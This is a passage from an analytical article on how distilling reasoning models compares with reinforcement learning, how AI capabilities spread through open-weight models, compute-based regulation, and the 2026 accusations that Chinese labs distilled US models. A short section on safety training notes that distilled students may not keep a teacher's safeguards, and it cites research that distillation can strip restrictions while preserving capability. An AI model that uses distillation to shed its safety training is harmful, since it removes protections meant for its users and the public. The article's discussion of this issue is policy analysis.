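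The researchers concluded that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment does not establish this, because the two distilled models also differed in other ways. DeepSeek's model learned from R1 on 800,000 examples, while the researchers' model learned from a different teacher on at most 30,000 examples, using only problems the base model could already solve. More data or harder problems could equally explain the difference.

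Another of their experiments suggests that RL does more than repeat what a model could already do. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct solutions from the RL-trained version instead, accuracy reached 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. The RL-trained version evidently wrote better solutions than the base model usually did, even if RL had not made more problems solvable.

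Some evidence supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions, where RL's advantage was large at first but narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

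Other work from the same year shows that RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but that ordinary training hides or cancels the gain. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that a problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of nearly 100%, so more practice on it cannot raise that number and can only concentrate the model on fewer kinds of solution. During ordinary RL, a 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Longer training alone did not help. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, the average pass@1 on two tests rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6.

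After training shifted toward problems with few or no successes, the model solved 63.3% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for the version trained with GRPO. The gain over the base model amounts to three problems. On three other tests, the new method only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point.

Cai and colleagues reported a larger effect from ordering problems by difficulty. Over three rounds, they found the limit of what a model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran RL. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Because it uses a teacher's solutions, this method combines distillation with RL. The test conditions also look unusual. One starting model scored 0% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt,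 although Thinking Machines Lab lists it at 86%. The tests probably cut long solutions short, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RL on a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters. They describe an early phase in which the model's range expanded, then a longer one in which it became more reliable within that range. Together, the 2026 results rule out the claim that RL can never add abilities, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that RL, as most developers run it on small models, mainly improves reliability.

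Distillation does not always widen a model's range either. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, tested on-policy distillation on eight student-teacher pairs. Single-attempt scores rose in all eight, but scores at the largest number of attempts fell in three of the four mathematics pairs. This is likely because on-policy distillation, like RL, trains the student on text it writes itself. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that under reverse KL the training signal can almost vanish for tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. In their tests, reverse KL failed to teach a student programming interfaces that appeared after the student's release, while forward KL, which fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimizes, succeeded. DeepSeek's simple method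 may therefore be better suited to teaching a small model something entirely new.

### When distillation's lead should shrink

If these explanations are right, distillation's lead should depend on how much the teacher can do that the student could not easily learn by trial and error. A better teacher seems to help. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 traces from their trillion-parameter model, and it scored 78.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the version DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. With a weaker teacher the lead should shrink, which fits Mistral's near tie. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher must offer capabilities the student has not already met in training, and that a higher score alone is not enough.

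Better RL should also narrow the gap. In Hu and colleagues' results, the distilled model led SimpleRL-32B by 34 points on AIME 2024 but DAPO-32B by only 11, although all three started from the same base model. A stronger starting model should have a similar effect, since fewer of its groups would be entirely wrong. But size alone does not close the gap. Tang and colleagues also trained a 104-billion-parameter model, which scored 71.2% after its first stage of RL and 86.2% when they used distillation instead.

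A student could also be too small to follow a strong teacher's long traces. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation works only when teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking, which might not be true of a very small student. The evidence from R1 suggests that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is large enough to benefit, at least if it specializes in mathematics. DeepSeek's smallest student solved almost 9 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and Kim and colleagues found that it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Neither result shows whether shorter traces or a weaker teacher would have worked better.

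## What does the result imply for the spread of AI capabilities and the value of frontier compute?

DeepSeek's experiment shows that a developer who has a strong reasoning model can give a much smaller model some of that ability with little extra computation. Some people conclude more broadly that whatever the most expensive models can do will soon run on cheap hardware, out of regulators' reach. This is fairly well supported for competition mathematics and programming when the larger teacher model is free to download, but less so for other abilities and for teachers whose owners hide the model's reasoning.

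### The diffusion argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A strong model's reasoning traces improve small models cheaply.
2. Developers of small models can obtain those traces.
3. The improved models run on modest hardware.
4. Their training takes too little computing to trigger rules based on training compute.

If all four are true, abilities that first appear in frontier models (the most capable of their time) soon reach people whom neither cost nor regulation would stop.

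DeepSeek's scores support the first premise for mathematics and code. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses them to estimate how much pretraining distillation can replace. The R1 students match other models' scores with several times less pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the larger figure because the savings vary so much between tests. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but calls its evidence for this shoddy. Part of that evidence is that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

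Factual knowledge seems to transfer less well. Hu and colleagues showed that a student can learn a way of working from 920 traces, but there are far more facts to learn, and a small model has less room to store them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. Distillation is also weaker for long tasks that involve software tools, because a model usually needs large-scale RL of its own to do them well.

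### Who can get the traces?

Anyone can get reasoning traces from R1, because DeepSeek published its weights under a license that allows distillation and the model outputs its full reasoning. Closed models are harder to distill. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that OpenAI did not show its models' reasoning traces by default, and that Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation.

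Closed models also don't give outsiders the token probabilities that classic and on-policy distillation require. A company can use these methods with its own models or with open ones, but a rival who sees only a closed model's text has to imitate that text instead. The second premise is therefore true of open teachers and only partly true of closed ones, so how fast capabilities spread depends heavily on how soon someone publishes a strong open model.

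### Hardware and compute thresholds

The third premise is mostly right. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes. The 32-billion-parameter student takes up 32 gigabytes, or about 16 with further compression, which is small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card. The student saves more memory than computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware were matching frontier performance within a year or less. That estimate covers small models made by any method, so we can't attribute all of this progress to distillation.

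The fourth premise is true of R1's students. Distilling the 32-billion-parameter student added less than 0.1% to the computation already used to pretrain its base model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the student read 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, which comes to about 2 × 10^21 operations. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 to pretrain the base model, assuming it trained on the full 18 trillion tokens reported for the Qwen2.5 family.

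Epoch AI puts the training compute of the May 2025 version of R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 operations. By this measure, the student took nearly as much compute to train as its teacher, and both fall below the main legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. Because R1 was already below both thresholds, distillation did not move its abilities from a regulated model to an unregulated one.

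The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, which has no separate test for distilled models. Neither version would cover the models distilled from R1, because R1 itself was too small to count as a frontier model and distilling it into a 32-billion-parameter student probably cost thousands of dollars, not millions. Regulators should worry more about models distilled cheaply from a much larger model, which could also fall outside both versions.

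### Safety training

R1's last round of RL included rewards for helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek trained the distilled models on examples produced before that round and documented no separate safety training for them. The distilled models may have learned some caution from the general examples or inherited it from their starting models.

Missing documentation is a reason not to assume that a teacher model's safeguards transfer along with its reasoning, though it doesn't show that they are lost. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's restrictions while preserving much of its ability. A developer can't take back such a model's weights after publishing them.

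### Training on a rival's outputs

DeepSeek distilled its own large model into small ones, whereas the political dispute is about companies training large models on a competitor's outputs. In that case the student may be about as big as the teacher, its developer usually sees only the teacher's text, and the copied material is one of many training inputs. DeepSeek's comparison doesn't estimate how much a developer gains this way.

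The dispute began with R1, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of having used outputs from OpenAI's models. In the 2025 *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek replied that R1's base model was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

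In February 2026 the American company Anthropic made a larger accusation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies violated its terms by generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools, and that models built this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

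The US government responded two months later. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. According to Asia Times, he wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies release competing products. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) reports that the government committed to share information with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

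The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, the bill would require the government to identify the companies responsible, publish a list of them and assess the role of distillation in their work. It would allow sanctions but not require them.

The accusations have grown since. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported in July that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. As of mid-October, the United States had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it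 fair use when US companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on US models' outputs.

### How much do rivals gain?

The US government made its strongest statement in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026). The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says it shortens development and cuts costs.

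The advisory's section on R1 has inconsistent dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have helped train the original R1, released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period.

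Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious in the spring. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much this helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they are so close behind US companies. She explained that it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model.

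Lambert is even more skeptical about DeepSeek, and expected its 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. A small dataset can have a large effect, since 920 traces were enough to transform Qwen2.5-32B. But that base model didn't already produce long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek already had R1. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Lambert estimates a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. That is at least 35 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its distilled R1 models.

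More broadly, he argues that the best models now need large amounts of RL, and that a model has to learn from solutions it generates itself, which is where most of the computing goes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point and the big gains come from RL afterward. This fits the experiments on combining the two methods, in which RL narrowed the gap between well-distilled and poorly distilled students. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups.

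Toner's position seems closest to the evidence. The companies probably gained something from such extensive efforts, but no public source measures how much, and most of the details come from competitors or from governments with an interest in the outcome.

### How far open models trail

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones gives a rough limit on how fast capabilities spread by any route. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open models on December 3, 2026 and counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI has also published several estimates of this lag.

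| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

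By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, so the lag has stayed at a few months for nearly two years. The true lag may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Closed developers may also reach a given score internally well before they release a model.

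A delay of a few months is still short when the abilities are dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation, because open developers also invent methods, copy published ones and buy computing power. The leading open models are large. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its abilities would have to be distilled again into a smaller model, with further losses, before they could run on a home computer.

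### What frontier compute is worth

The roughly $6 million that news reports often gave as the cost of R1 was for training its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million GPU hours. In the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek reported another 147,000 GPU hours for the reasoning training: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At the company's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the reasoning training cost $294,000. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call the V3 figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of the data they accuse DeepSeek of taking.

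These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many students a teacher must train before the compute saved equals the compute used to train the teacher. On-policy distillation saved Qwen 16,120 GPU hours for one student compared with RL. At that rate, it would take about nine students to offset the 147,000 GPU hours used to train R1, or about 180 if the base model's pretraining is included. The estimate is only illustrative because it mixes two companies' figures, for different models and probably different chips. It also assumes R1 has no use except teaching.

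DeepSeek released six distilled models, fewer than the nine it would need to save money after paying to train R1. But R1's weights are public, so anyone else can distill from it without paying to train it, and they save money from the first model.

If distillation lets others copy a frontier model's abilities, frontier spending may be worth less than it used to be. Just Security argues that US companies invest billions in training and can recover the money only if their models' abilities stay proprietary, which copying undermines. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could also weaken US limits on chip sales to China, because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of American models instead of building everything themselves.

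Others conclude that frontier compute is worth more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training gets cheaper, companies put the savings into smarter models and end up spending more. Distillation is a second reason, because one expensive teacher can improve any number of students, and better teachers produce better students. DeepSeek's own view that progress beyond current limits may need larger-scale RL also supports this conclusion. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation itself takes advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. Anthropic has long supported those controls and competes with the companies they restrict. But Lambert, who doubts that distillation matters as much as Anthropic suggests, also thinks restricting chips would have far more effect than trying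 to stop distillation.

However, a distilled model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus. He credits this largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus.

The two views are compatible because a frontier developer may keep only part of the benefit its computing creates. A company could train a teacher model that improves hundreds of other models and still struggle to earn its money back. How much of the benefit it keeps depends on how long its lead lasts and whether it sells access to its best model.

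The evidence suggests that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of the compute that labs behind the frontier lack. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and the company now called Z.ai combined, and guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. On Epoch AI's capability index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations of training, while GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with about 11 times as much. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot had five more months of general progress to draw on, so distillation explains at most part of the difference in compute.

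Recent restrictions may show how much followers depend on distillation and on their own compute. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both new US limits on overseas data centers and stronger blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the two arrived together, nobody can yet separate their effects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot could not get by mainly on distillation.
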